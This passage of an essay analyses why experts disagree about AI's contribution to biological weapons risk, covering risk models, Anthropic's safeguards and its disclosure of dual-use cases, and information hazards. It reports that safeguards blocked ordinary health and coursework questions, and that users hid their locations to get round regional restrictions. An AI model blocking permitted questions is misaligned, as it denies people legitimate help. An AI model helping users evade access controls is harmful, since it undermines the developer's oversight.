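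Her title refers to the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a man who has never seen a larger river thinks a small one mighty. She argues that people likewise assume the worst attack so far is the worst possible. When Mahajan's contacts call a large bioterrorist attack a low-probability event, she answers that it is closer to an inevitability. The two descriptions can be compatible, because an event with a 1% chance each year has about a 63% chance of happening within a century. But she also finds it surprising that such an attack has not happened yet. If her view implies that one was likely by now, its absence is some evidence against that view.

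### Adding safeguards before the evidence is clear

AI developers have to decide what to release while these arguments continue. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, describes this as a precautionary decision. Better test results meant that Anthropic could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

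The reasoning compares two mistakes. Unneeded safeguards inconvenience researchers and customers, while missing safeguards might contribute to a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent it, adding them makes sense whenever the probability of catastrophe is above one in 1,000. Outsiders therefore could not tell from Anthropic's decision whether it thought the danger was 1% likely or 60% likely. Soon after the release, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quoted Anthropic's description of the measures as "precautionary and provisional" and asked whether developers' tests capture the real danger. The new protections do not prove that the model is dangerous, though developers' own warnings can encourage readers to think so.

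Some biologists think the warnings go well beyond the evidence. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering and of making strong claims about biological risk while giving the public little evidence that it understands biology. The biologist complains that when Claude Fable 5 was released, its safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and fears that governments will make such restrictions compulsory. Readers cannot check an anonymous author's expertise, but the complaint about the safeguards is plausible because Anthropic later loosened them.

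A more general problem with requiring a developer to rule out danger is that a weak test can prevent it from doing so, just as a strong model can. A company might therefore keep restrictions because it hasn't found a good way to show that they are unnecessary. However, Anthropic's decisions have not all favoured caution, as its CB-2 judgements show.

The concern has also shifted from AI helping novices to AI helping experts. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The evidence on its current models is uncertain, so it can no longer rule this out and restricts a wide range of biological questions "out of an abundance of caution".

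### What Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

The September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. Three involved viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. All the work was dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because identifying people who may have done nothing wrong could harm them.

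The evidence that these people had the opportunity is fairly strong. They were working scientists with institutional support, and one funding application described access to a high-containment laboratory.

The evidence that AI gave these researchers new capability is weaker. In a project on how bird flu adapts to mammals, Anthropic's safeguards limited the researcher to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. This probably saved a lot of time, but the researchers may have been able to write the application themselves. The proposed experiment was also expected to make a virus less harmful.

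Intent is the least certain. In one application, researchers proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, to find mutations that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. They appeared from the application to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in official progress reports. The users also disguised their locations to use Claude where Anthropic does not offer it.

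Hiding a location is suspicious only if honest scientists would be less likely to do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 100 such projects serves a weapons programme and that all of those hide their location. If 80% of the innocent projects also hide it, because they could not otherwise use Claude, then concealment raises the probability of a weapons link only from 1% to about 1.25%. If only 5% of them hide it, the probability rises to about 17%. The regional ban makes the 80% figure more realistic. The ban does not explain the vague progress reports, so they are better evidence that somebody had something to hide, although a scientist might also be vague to keep results from competitors.

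Anthropic argues that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because capable ones know how to make their work look legitimate. It adds that some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work, as happened to many scientists in the Soviet programme. Both claims are reasonable, but together they leave a researcher with few ways to appear innocent. It therefore helps to know how common innocent research is. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases it published are among the most notable it found, so they do not represent typical use.

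Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked institutions of concern want American AI models for dual-use research and will evade restrictions to get them, but not as evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude. It also reports that its filter largely failed to hinder the toxin work. The filter is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and it cannot detect an expert's intent. Anthropic therefore wants to check who its users are as well as what they ask. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND similarly proposes tiered access to data, which would reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists.

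### Different readings of the same cases

Specialists who read the disclosure came to very different conclusions. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, quotes two former officials who reviewed it before publication. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, saw in it "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. Both went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether the military institute's research was meant for a weapon.

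Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal Science that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek article summarising his argument, explains that researchers often study mutations already seen in nature to learn how a virus spreads or causes disease. Andersen also worries that companies like Anthropic can decide which research is too dangerous and shut it down.

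At the opposite extreme, Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of gain-of-function research, argues in *Anthropic Park* that the only reason to do such work on the mosquito-borne virus today is to threaten or do harm. This claim is too strong. Even Anthropic, which found the project worrying, acknowledges that similar research could help develop vaccines and treatments.

Wain-Hobson says in a second essay, *Anthropic Park 2*, that among the people whose comments Science collected, those with security and public health backgrounds tended to see danger, while academics tended to play it down. His examples fit this pattern only loosely. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to determine whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, their institution's affiliations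 and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Kevin Esvelt, an academic biologist at MIT, agreed that nothing in the cases pointed to an imminent attack but was still very worried, because AI is accelerating advanced biology while drug supply chains are fragile and public trust in health institutions is falling. The retired virologist Marc Eloit thought that scientists could have done the same work without AI, but that AI put the methods within reach of more people and that the risk of finding new ways to make viruses more harmful was very real.

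Koblentz's answer is the most useful for an outsider because he says what evidence would change the assessment. Anthropic has chosen not to publish much of that evidence. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants someone other than the developers to examine the most powerful models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes him as saying that the public needs to know these models are being reviewed for serious national security risks.

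### An earlier split among biosecurity specialists

These disagreements already appeared in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* (2024), which collects the views of biosecurity experts from government, foundations, universities and companies. The interviews took place about a year before publication, so the experts were discussing early versions of ChatGPT, and some may since have changed their minds.

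One expert called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" and said LLMs were no threat at all, because learning complex laboratory work from a language model is much harder than people imagine. Another expected knowledge barriers to fall faster than they had previously thought. This expert was most concerned about "meta" knowledge, which is knowing what questions an attacker would need to ask. The expert said that most would-be attackers do not know how to think about a biological weapon as a whole system, and that AI might soon do this for them.

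A third specialist had heard for 20 years that each new technology would make everyone capable of bioterrorism, and found the current discussion a little too alarmist. But they also thought some of the AI tools were potentially very powerful and becoming accessible very quickly. Another said work once expected to take decades, such as designing new pathogens, might now be feasible in months or years.

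Several of the experts nevertheless recommended screening DNA orders. The one who dismissed LLMs thought design tools would eventually make it too easy to get past existing checks, and wanted the US government to pay for better checks. Another, who saw AI as an urgent threat, thought that screening both customers and orders might work better than regulating AI. They could agree because DNA screening is useful whether the danger comes from a chatbot, a design tool or neither.

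Later evidence has supported both the sceptics and their opponents on some points. One expert said that anything an LLM could tell you was already available through Google. By early 2025, according to Moulange, an OpenAI model scored about 45% on SecureBio's test of practical virology problems, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. Moulange still meets security experts who insist that tacit knowledge is a permanent barrier and have never heard of the test. But a written test does not show that a novice could do the work, and the later laboratory trial gave the sceptics some support.

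### Jason Kaelber's middle position

In October 2026 Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and studies how viruses move between species, tried to describe a position between two camps. He says one camp fears that a superhuman AI will invent a virus that ends civilisation. The other, in which he includes Claus Wilke, thinks that AI adds nothing to what the best human experts can do, and that attackers could never assemble the expertise they would need. He worries that the first camp's view leads to unrealistic and destabilising policies, and that the second's leads to complacency.

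Kaelber thinks AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. But he does not think the tools can invent a completely new virus, or let anyone manufacture one without access to the biological supply chain.

His best evidence comes from protein design. In 2022, a team had to test about 1,000 designs, on average, to find one protein that attached to its target. By 2025, it needed to test about two. This probably matters most to small, trained teams, which can now attempt projects that used to require far more people and money. A complete novice may be unable to make and test even two designs, and a large state programme could already afford to test 1,000.

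The step from proteins to viruses is less certain. Scientists can fairly easily measure whether a protein attaches to its target, but it is much harder to test how a changed virus would behave in a human population. Kaelber's other example, a company's redesign of a harmless virus to carry treatments into the brain, took months and involved animal testing. He thinks states, companies and some university laboratories could easily do work on that scale, and he expects the necessary team to keep shrinking.

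Kaelber concludes that the main defence against AI-enabled attacks in the near term is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI. He doubts that slowing the development of frontier models or strengthening their safeguards would prevent biological threats as well as it might prevent cyber-attacks, because the most important tools for biological design are not chatbots. The following month, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins, which weakens the distinction between chatbots and biological design tools.

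## What exactly do the experts disagree about?

Before answering "Does AI raise biological risk?", a specialist would need to know details the question leaves out, such as which AI system it is about, who is using it, how much harm would count, by when, and compared with what. Public statements rarely cover all of this. As a result, many apparent disputes are between compatible claims, as was the one between Amodei and Batalis.

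Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that the biggest issue with AI will be "its use in biological conflict", according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. CSET warns that focusing only on AI may distract from more basic gaps in biosecurity. Schmidt is comparing the problems that AI might cause, while CSET is comparing the causes of biological risk. Both could be right, because biological conflict could be the worst problem AI causes even if AI adds fairly little to biological risk overall.

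The same post quotes Amodei as saying that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. This need not contradict Olvera's view that AI does not yet give attackers much reason to switch to biology, because Amodei is talking about what people may become able to do, and she about what they would choose to do with today's AI. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says in enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek account of a Guardian analysis, that AI strengthens existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. This also seems to conflict with Amodei's view, but Lentzos is describing states and organisations that already have scientists and laboratories, which she considers the most serious concern today.

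Other statements use different baselines. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism*, Hiebert quotes an article by Greg McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which claims that technological advances mean the barriers to biological weapons are "falling apart". Hiebert also cites an OpenAI study that found GPT-4 gave users only a marginal advantage over ordinary internet searches. Both claims could be true if the internet had already removed many of the barriers. Neither is much evidence about the models of late 2026, since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

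Experts may also have different amounts of harm in mind. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. It has been a minor danger in the past, but people who worry about it are usually thinking of an epidemic. Righetti studies only outbreaks that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. Wilke thinks an AI-designed agent might one day kill a couple of thousand, so he could accept that AI makes attacks more dangerous and still give a very low estimate for the outbreaks Righetti studies.

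In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Many scientists argue that biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, according to *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, Rosetta Commons' summary of a Nature article. These claims are compatible, because a tool can be useful to both sides and still help one more. Rosetta Commons is a network of laboratories that develop protein-design software, so its members have an interest in concluding that defenders benefit more, though that does not make the conclusion wrong.

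### A simple model of the risk

It is easier to see where people really disagree if they put their views into the same calculation. A simple version is:

annual risk = number of capable people × chance that each one tries in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Strictly, this gives the expected number of successful attacks per year, but when that number is small, it almost equals the probability of at least one. If 10,000 people are capable of an attack, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds, the annual risk is 0.1%. The table shows how different effects of AI would change that risk. All the numbers are invented.

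| What AI changes | Capable people | Chance that each tries in a year | Chance of success | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.1% |
| A few more people become capable | 11,000 | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.11% |
| Many novices become capable | 100,000 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1% |
| Trained groups succeed more often | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 30% | 0.3% |
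| More people want to try | 10,000 | 3 in a million | 10% | 0.3% |
| Defences improve more than attacks | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 5% | 0.05% |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley roughly expects AI to make a few more people capable of a biological attack, while Amodei fears it will make many novices capable. Lentzos and Kaelber are more concerned about trained groups. Sundaram worries about the norm against biological weapons, which affects how many people or states want to pursue them. The scientists whom Rosetta Commons describes expect AI to help defence more than attack.

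The row for novices probably overstates the danger, because it uses the same success rate for the 90,000 newcomers as for the original 10,000. If only 1% of the newcomers' attempts succeeded, the annual risk would be 0.19% instead of 1%. Effects can also multiply, so if AI made many novices capable and tripled everyone's chance of attempting an attack, the annual risk would be 3%.

The model also helps clarify an argument about bottlenecks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the hardest stage limits an attacker's overall chance of success, so better information may make little difference unless AI also helps with the physical work. Righetti's interviewees, however, emphasised that no single step blocks every attempt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the information right and a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work.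 The overall chance is 0.5%, and perfect information would raise it only to 1%. Two specialists could both be right if one said that AI had doubled the chance of success and the other said that the attempt would still almost certainly fail.

### How many people are capable already?

Specialists disagree about how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, even before they consider AI. Olvera gives two estimates in a note to her opening essay. Matt Sharkey estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities. Michael Montague estimated 40 to 70, although he started with a much larger population.

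Sharkey began with about 100,000 people, roughly 40,000 life-science faculty and 60,000 doctoral students. He assumed that about 75% have a basic genetic-engineering skill, that 20–30% of those have access to the right equipment, and that about a third of those left would work out the method from published research without help.

The arithmetic in Olvera's note does not quite follow these steps. Seventy-five per cent of 100,000 is 75,000, and 20–30% of that is 15,000 to 22,500, but the note gives 20,000 to 30,000, which is 20–30% of the original 100,000. Either the 75% was left out by mistake, or Sharkey meant the equipment figure to apply to everyone. If all three filters apply in turn, his final estimate should be 5,000 to 7,500.

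Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including scientists and technicians in industry. He assumed that one in ten knows how to complete a particularly difficult technical step, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in 100 has long-term unsupervised access. Applying these fractions gives the note's figure of 40 to 70 people.

Most of the gap comes from the filter for unsupervised access. Without it, Montague's estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000, which overlaps with Sharkey's corrected range. If Sharkey had applied the same filter, his corrected estimate would have fallen to between 50 and 75. Sharkey mostly counted people with the skill and equipment, while Montague counted only those who could also work unnoticed for a long time.

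Some real disagreement remains. Sharkey thought adding the private sector could make his figure 1.5 to 3 times higher, so his estimate for a similar population would still be a few times Montague's, rather than a hundred times. Olvera reports that they disagreed about how hard the difficult step is and whether colleagues would notice unauthorised work. An AI system might help with the technical step, but it cannot provide a private laboratory. Even if it gave everyone in Montague's population the missing knowledge, his estimate would rise only to between 400 and 700.

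### How Righetti turns test results into risk

Righetti's report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, does this kind of calculation in much more detail. It starts from a problem with developers' tests. A trial might show that an AI system helps 10% more science graduates to complete a difficult virology task, but it is unclear how much more likely that makes an epidemic.

Righetti considers only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. His model multiplies six factors:

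- the number of people with a given education and enough money;
- the share who could recreate a known virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as detection;
- the chance that such a person would try in a given year;
- the chance that a release would start an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it did.

He makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else with enough money. There are about 20 million graduates and 150,000 biologists with doctorates, but he thinks about 20% of the biologists could do the laboratory work, compared with only 1% of the graduates. He also assumes a biologist is ten times as likely to try.

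From these figures he estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide are capable today. He puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker at 0.15%, with about 2,000 expected deaths a year. The death figure is an average over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which millions might die. His central figures come from a computer simulation that draws each factor from a range, so they do not multiply exactly.

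His estimates for AI assume that future systems pass two tests. AI must raise the share of graduates who succeed at the laboratory task by ten percentage points, and it must help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. He estimates that if AI passed both and nobody added safeguards, the number of capable people would rise about 11-fold, to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise to 1.05%, and expected deaths to about 14,000.

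The risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack. Even this increase depends partly on his guess that people with and without degrees would be twice as likely to try if they knew AI could help them succeed. Without that assumption, his central figures would give a four- to fivefold increase.

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model. The experts included Kathleen Vogel, who helped to develop the tacit-knowledge argument. The reviewers' median estimates had the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, which was close to Righetti's own estimate. But they had read a draft containing his numbers, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Individual reviewers still differed so much that some of their 90% ranges for the same factor did not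 overlap. The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also gives 0.1% and 0.6%, but presents them as the author's conclusion.

Righetti's 90% range for today's annual risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold difference. He is less sure of this starting risk than of how much AI would multiply it. He thinks a model like this can help officials and companies judge whether a test result is worrying and whether a safeguard is worth its cost, though he does not claim it can make the decision for them. It can also show which assumptions matter most. Readers can enter their own numbers in an online version. The evidence is fairly good on how many people have the relevant education and how deadly epidemics are, but much poorer on who would try to cause one and whether a particular virus would spread.

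The result covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious agents, which would all add to the risk, so a low estimate would not show that AI poses little biological danger overall.

### What they still disagree about

Two specialists can agree on the scenario and the model and still reach different answers. They may disagree about what holds attackers back, how often people will try, how quickly AI and defences will improve, or who should bear the burden of proof. It helps to know which of these they disagree about, because an experiment could settle a question about laboratory skill but not one about values.

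**Bottlenecks.** Righetti's interviewees disagreed strongly about laboratory skill. Some thought even a trained biologist would struggle to recreate a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. Some responded to the common argument that students need long supervised practice by saying that students vary a lot in talent, and that many of the best-known cases date from the 1980s and 1990s, before laboratory methods became simpler.

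Researchers can test much of this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes improvement in knowledge from "real uplift", which requires people to carry out the work. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring five abilities separately: finding information, planning experiments, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. This would show whether AI helps at the stage where people get stuck.

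The risk also depends on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti estimates that of those who work for a month, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Experts expect most successes among science graduates to come from the few who persist for at least a year. An AI system that helped only these people would therefore add less risk than one that let beginners succeed before they gave up.

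**Intent and base rates.** Estimates of how many people would try differ much more widely. Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts per million people per year from past attempts to obtain biological and other unconventional weapons, and about 0.1 by comparing epidemic terrorism with other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. Some answers in an expert survey were as high as 100, but he suspected those respondents had misread the question.

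The public record may also be incomplete. Righetti counted about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend such an attack. If they are right, the public record misses most cases, but outsiders cannot check this. A government agency with private records could narrow the range of estimates much more easily than a virologist could.

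A similar pattern appears in cybersecurity, where there are many more attacks to study. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts differed much more about how AI would change quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about how it would change probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

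Some people who say AI is not dangerous mean only today's models, and would change their minds if the models improved enough. They disagree about when that will happen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a group of 46 experts who expected AI to match top virology teams at solving laboratory problems only after 2030, but tests soon showed that it already had. The paper concludes that experts consistently underestimate AI progress in their own fields. One missed forecast cannot show that, but it is a good reason to ask how sceptics arrived at their timetables before relying on them.

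Forecasts of defence are just as uncertain. Righetti notes that better and compulsory screening of DNA orders would change his estimates. Rosetta Commons argues that the same AI tools may speed up work on diagnostic tests and treatments. But a treatment designed on a computer still has to work in patients and reach them in time. Someone who thinks it will take months to get a working treatment to patients will be less reassured than someone who thinks it will take weeks, even if they agree about what attackers can do.

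People who agree about the size of a risk can still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Suppose two officials both accept the reviewers' estimate of a 0.6% annual risk with AI. One sees thousands of expected deaths and wants safeguards unless a developer can show that they are unnecessary. The other sees a 99.4% chance that no such epidemic will happen that year and wants proof of danger before anyone blocks legitimate research. A better estimate might not bring them closer to agreement.

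Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, but argues that the inquiry should continue. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, goes further. In Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, he accepts that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's biological abilities will advance or who will first try to exploit them, but says preventive measures should be built now. His position is easier to accept for measures that would also help against natural epidemics than for restrictions that help only if the threat is real.

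The argument over Anthropic's September disclosure was also partly about the burden of proof. When Koblentz asked for more context before judging the research, Wain-Hobson objected that the researchers had tried to hide who they were, which he did not think conscientious scientists would do. He counts the missing information against them, while Koblentz sees it as a reason to withhold judgement. But because Anthropic did not name the researchers, outsiders could not have checked them even if they had been open about their work.

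## What keeps experts from sharing their reasons, and how can it be done safely?

Anthropic withheld the researchers' names partly to protect them. Biosecurity specialists more often keep quiet because they think the facts are dangerous. Someone who believes a route to an epidemic is easier than the public assumes can hardly prove it without describing the route.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave the term its usual definition and sorted these hazards by the form the information takes. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard. A general idea can also be hazardous, because a well-trained person may be able to work out the details alone. An attention hazard involves no new information. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm to find a good one, and experts shorten that search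 when they all discuss the same weakness.

Drawing attention to a fact can be dangerous (an "attention hazard"), which weakens the common defence that the fact is already on the internet. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. Japan developed biological weapons after inferring from an international agreement against them that Western powers thought they were useful. Al-Qaeda started its biological programme because American officials seemed so worried about bioterrorism. But hiding a subject can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

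How dangerous a fact is also depends on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are a few skilled states, they probably already know any fact that is easy to discover, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If they are a large number of unskilled people, not knowing that fact may be what stops most of them. A specialist who worries about states and one who worries about amateurs can therefore read the same draft and disagree about whether to publish it. Lewis and colleagues add that many potential risks arise only when somebody has several pieces of information, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to give away.

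### When the most optimistic person decides

Suppose ten laboratories make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 90% chance of recognising this. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. More generally, if *N* people can each act alone and each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

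Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The group gets it wrong because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. This happens even though nobody in the example is selfish, and even if the laboratories do not lean towards publishing on average. In the paper's model, each person's estimate is off by a random amount. If the true harm is as large as a typical error, four people are enough to raise the chance of a mistake to about 50%.

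If the ten laboratories voted and all obeyed the majority, the chance of publication would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. Both figures hold only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. But scientists share teachers and journals, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and voting would help less than this.

People often cannot hold a vote, because they do not know who else has made the discovery or because consulting others would reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone in this position should ask why nobody else has published, and should require a stronger case for publishing the more people there are who could have done so. The curse can also keep useful work from being published, since if any one of ten reviewers can block a paper, the most pessimistic reviewer decides whether it appears.

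The laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, may be a real case. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether it happened because one scientist in 100 chose to do work that the rest would have left alone. An expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours drew a different lesson, that specialists had to publicise the danger of somebody making smallpox because it was getting too little attention and governments could do something about it. The two views are compatible because a person can warn politicians that something is possible without explaining how to do it, although the warning is itself an attention hazard.

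Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, builds on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues respond in the original paper that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. Biology gives a further reason for caution, because even if most people who defied their colleagues did some good, a single mistake that led to an epidemic could outweigh all of it.

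### What silence costs

In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Because there was no treatment, the journal let them publish without the genetic sequence. This was a responsible decision given what they knew, but it limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the strain, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and showed that an existing antitoxin worked. Secrecy had probably delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it looked.

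None of the 11 experts who discussed information hazards with 80,000 Hours wanted to publish recipes, but they disagreed about how much else to say. The most cautious would speak publicly only when there was no other way to reach the people who needed to know, and pointed out that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Another thought that honest detail would deter attackers because the work would take years, cost a lot and probably get them caught, whereas a story about someone killing a billion people from a garage might inspire them.

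This second expert also said that secrecy hinders defenders. Companies that sell DNA have to judge whether an order is dangerous, but the government gives them only some of the sequences it is worried about, so a company could unknowingly sell one that officials know to be harmful. A third expert, when new to biosecurity, struggled to find out what problem they were supposed to be solving because nobody would spell it out. A fourth had heard many of the field's secrets and was "generally pretty unimpressed" by them, though information that does not impress a specialist might still help a beginner.

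Classified evidence is a particular problem for outsiders. In interviews for the same series, Franz and Alexanian asked 14 experts about common misconceptions. One said that much of the published writing on biological weapons is wrong, that the truth is hard to discuss because so much of it is classified, and that a determined small group could make and deliver some weapons relatively easily. Another said almost the opposite, that people constantly underestimate the skills involved, and that much of the process of turning a pathogen into a weapon may never appear in the open literature.

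Both experts appeal to knowledge that readers do not have, so readers cannot use it to decide between them. The first expert's only specific evidence, that the Soviet Union developed smallpox as a weapon, is public. It shows that a state may want a contagious weapon even though the disease could spread back to its own people, but not that a small group could make one.

### Deference, and the certainty trough

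Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to determine how to do the most good with limited time and money, work on preventing the worst possible pandemics. Some of them complain that secrecy makes junior people defer to senior ones. Newcomers who are not allowed to hear a detailed scenario cannot judge it, so they tend to adopt the conclusion of someone who has heard it.

One expert on information hazards said that this creates "very unhealthy status hierarchies", and that a few people had used concerns about dangerous information to gain a lot of power. The expert liked most of these people, but had seen them make too many mistakes in reasoning about subjects where the evidence was public to trust them on subjects where it was not. Outsiders can also judge people by how they reason about public evidence, although someone who is careless about one subject may be careful about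 another.

Deference can also make agreement look stronger than it is. If one senior specialist has studied a scenario and 20 colleagues have adopted the conclusion, a survey will show 21 experts in agreement, but only one has examined the evidence. An expert told Franz and Alexanian that some people, including senior ones, were overconfident in their accounts of how an attack might happen, and that many others were too quick to defer.

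The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a related pattern in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book about the guidance of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how their tests could mislead. People who supported the missiles but had not done the tests were more confident. Those who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival weapon had the most doubts. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

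In the debate about AI and biology, the people in the trough would be the officials, campaigners and company managers who quote test results they did not produce. MacKenzie's curve is a sketch based on one field, so it may not hold everywhere. The overconfident senior specialists fit it badly, since they are often confident about scenarios they worked out themselves. The curve is still a good reason to ask whoever ran a test what might be wrong with it before relying on the result.

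### Interests on every side

Olvera says that advocacy and policy organisations have incentives to focus on worst cases. This is plausible, because people donate to such groups to prevent disasters, and a finding that the danger is small could reduce donations. AI companies have reasons both to emphasise the risk and to play it down. A frightening test result advertises how capable a model is and may encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, while a reassuring result makes the model easier to release and sell.

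Scientists who work with pathogens may lose funding or permission for their research if governments tighten the rules, so they have a reason to play down the danger. They also need to publish because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, universities rarely give tenure for papers that scientists choose to withhold. But secrecy can serve their interests too, since withholding a strain or a sequence holds back competing laboratories. Journalists need readers, who are more likely to click on a story about an AI-designed supervirus than on one about contaminated cultures.

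One expert told 80,000 Hours that countries usually avoid accusing each other of having biological weapons programmes because they want to keep working together, and that the danger of the information has little to do with it. If so, the absence of an accusation is only weak evidence that a country has no programme.

Medicine has fairly good evidence that financial interests influence researchers' conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored drug and medical device studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The evidence that such interests change what people believe is much weaker in biosecurity. Olvera does not try to measure the effect she describes, and Wain-Hobson's contrast between security specialists and academics rests on a handful of comments. Even a clear link between experts' jobs and their views would be hard to interpret,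 because people who already fear epidemics are more likely to take jobs preventing them.

A motive is also a poor reason to reject an argument. The expert who thinks small groups could make biological weapons dismisses a book based on interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists, almost certainly Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's, because such people would naturally exaggerate how special their skills were. They may have, but the Russian she questioned after the anthrax letters at first made the work sound easy. Pride also cannot explain why one Soviet institute failed for two years to reproduce another's weapon. A sceptic would need evidence about the institute to dismiss that case.

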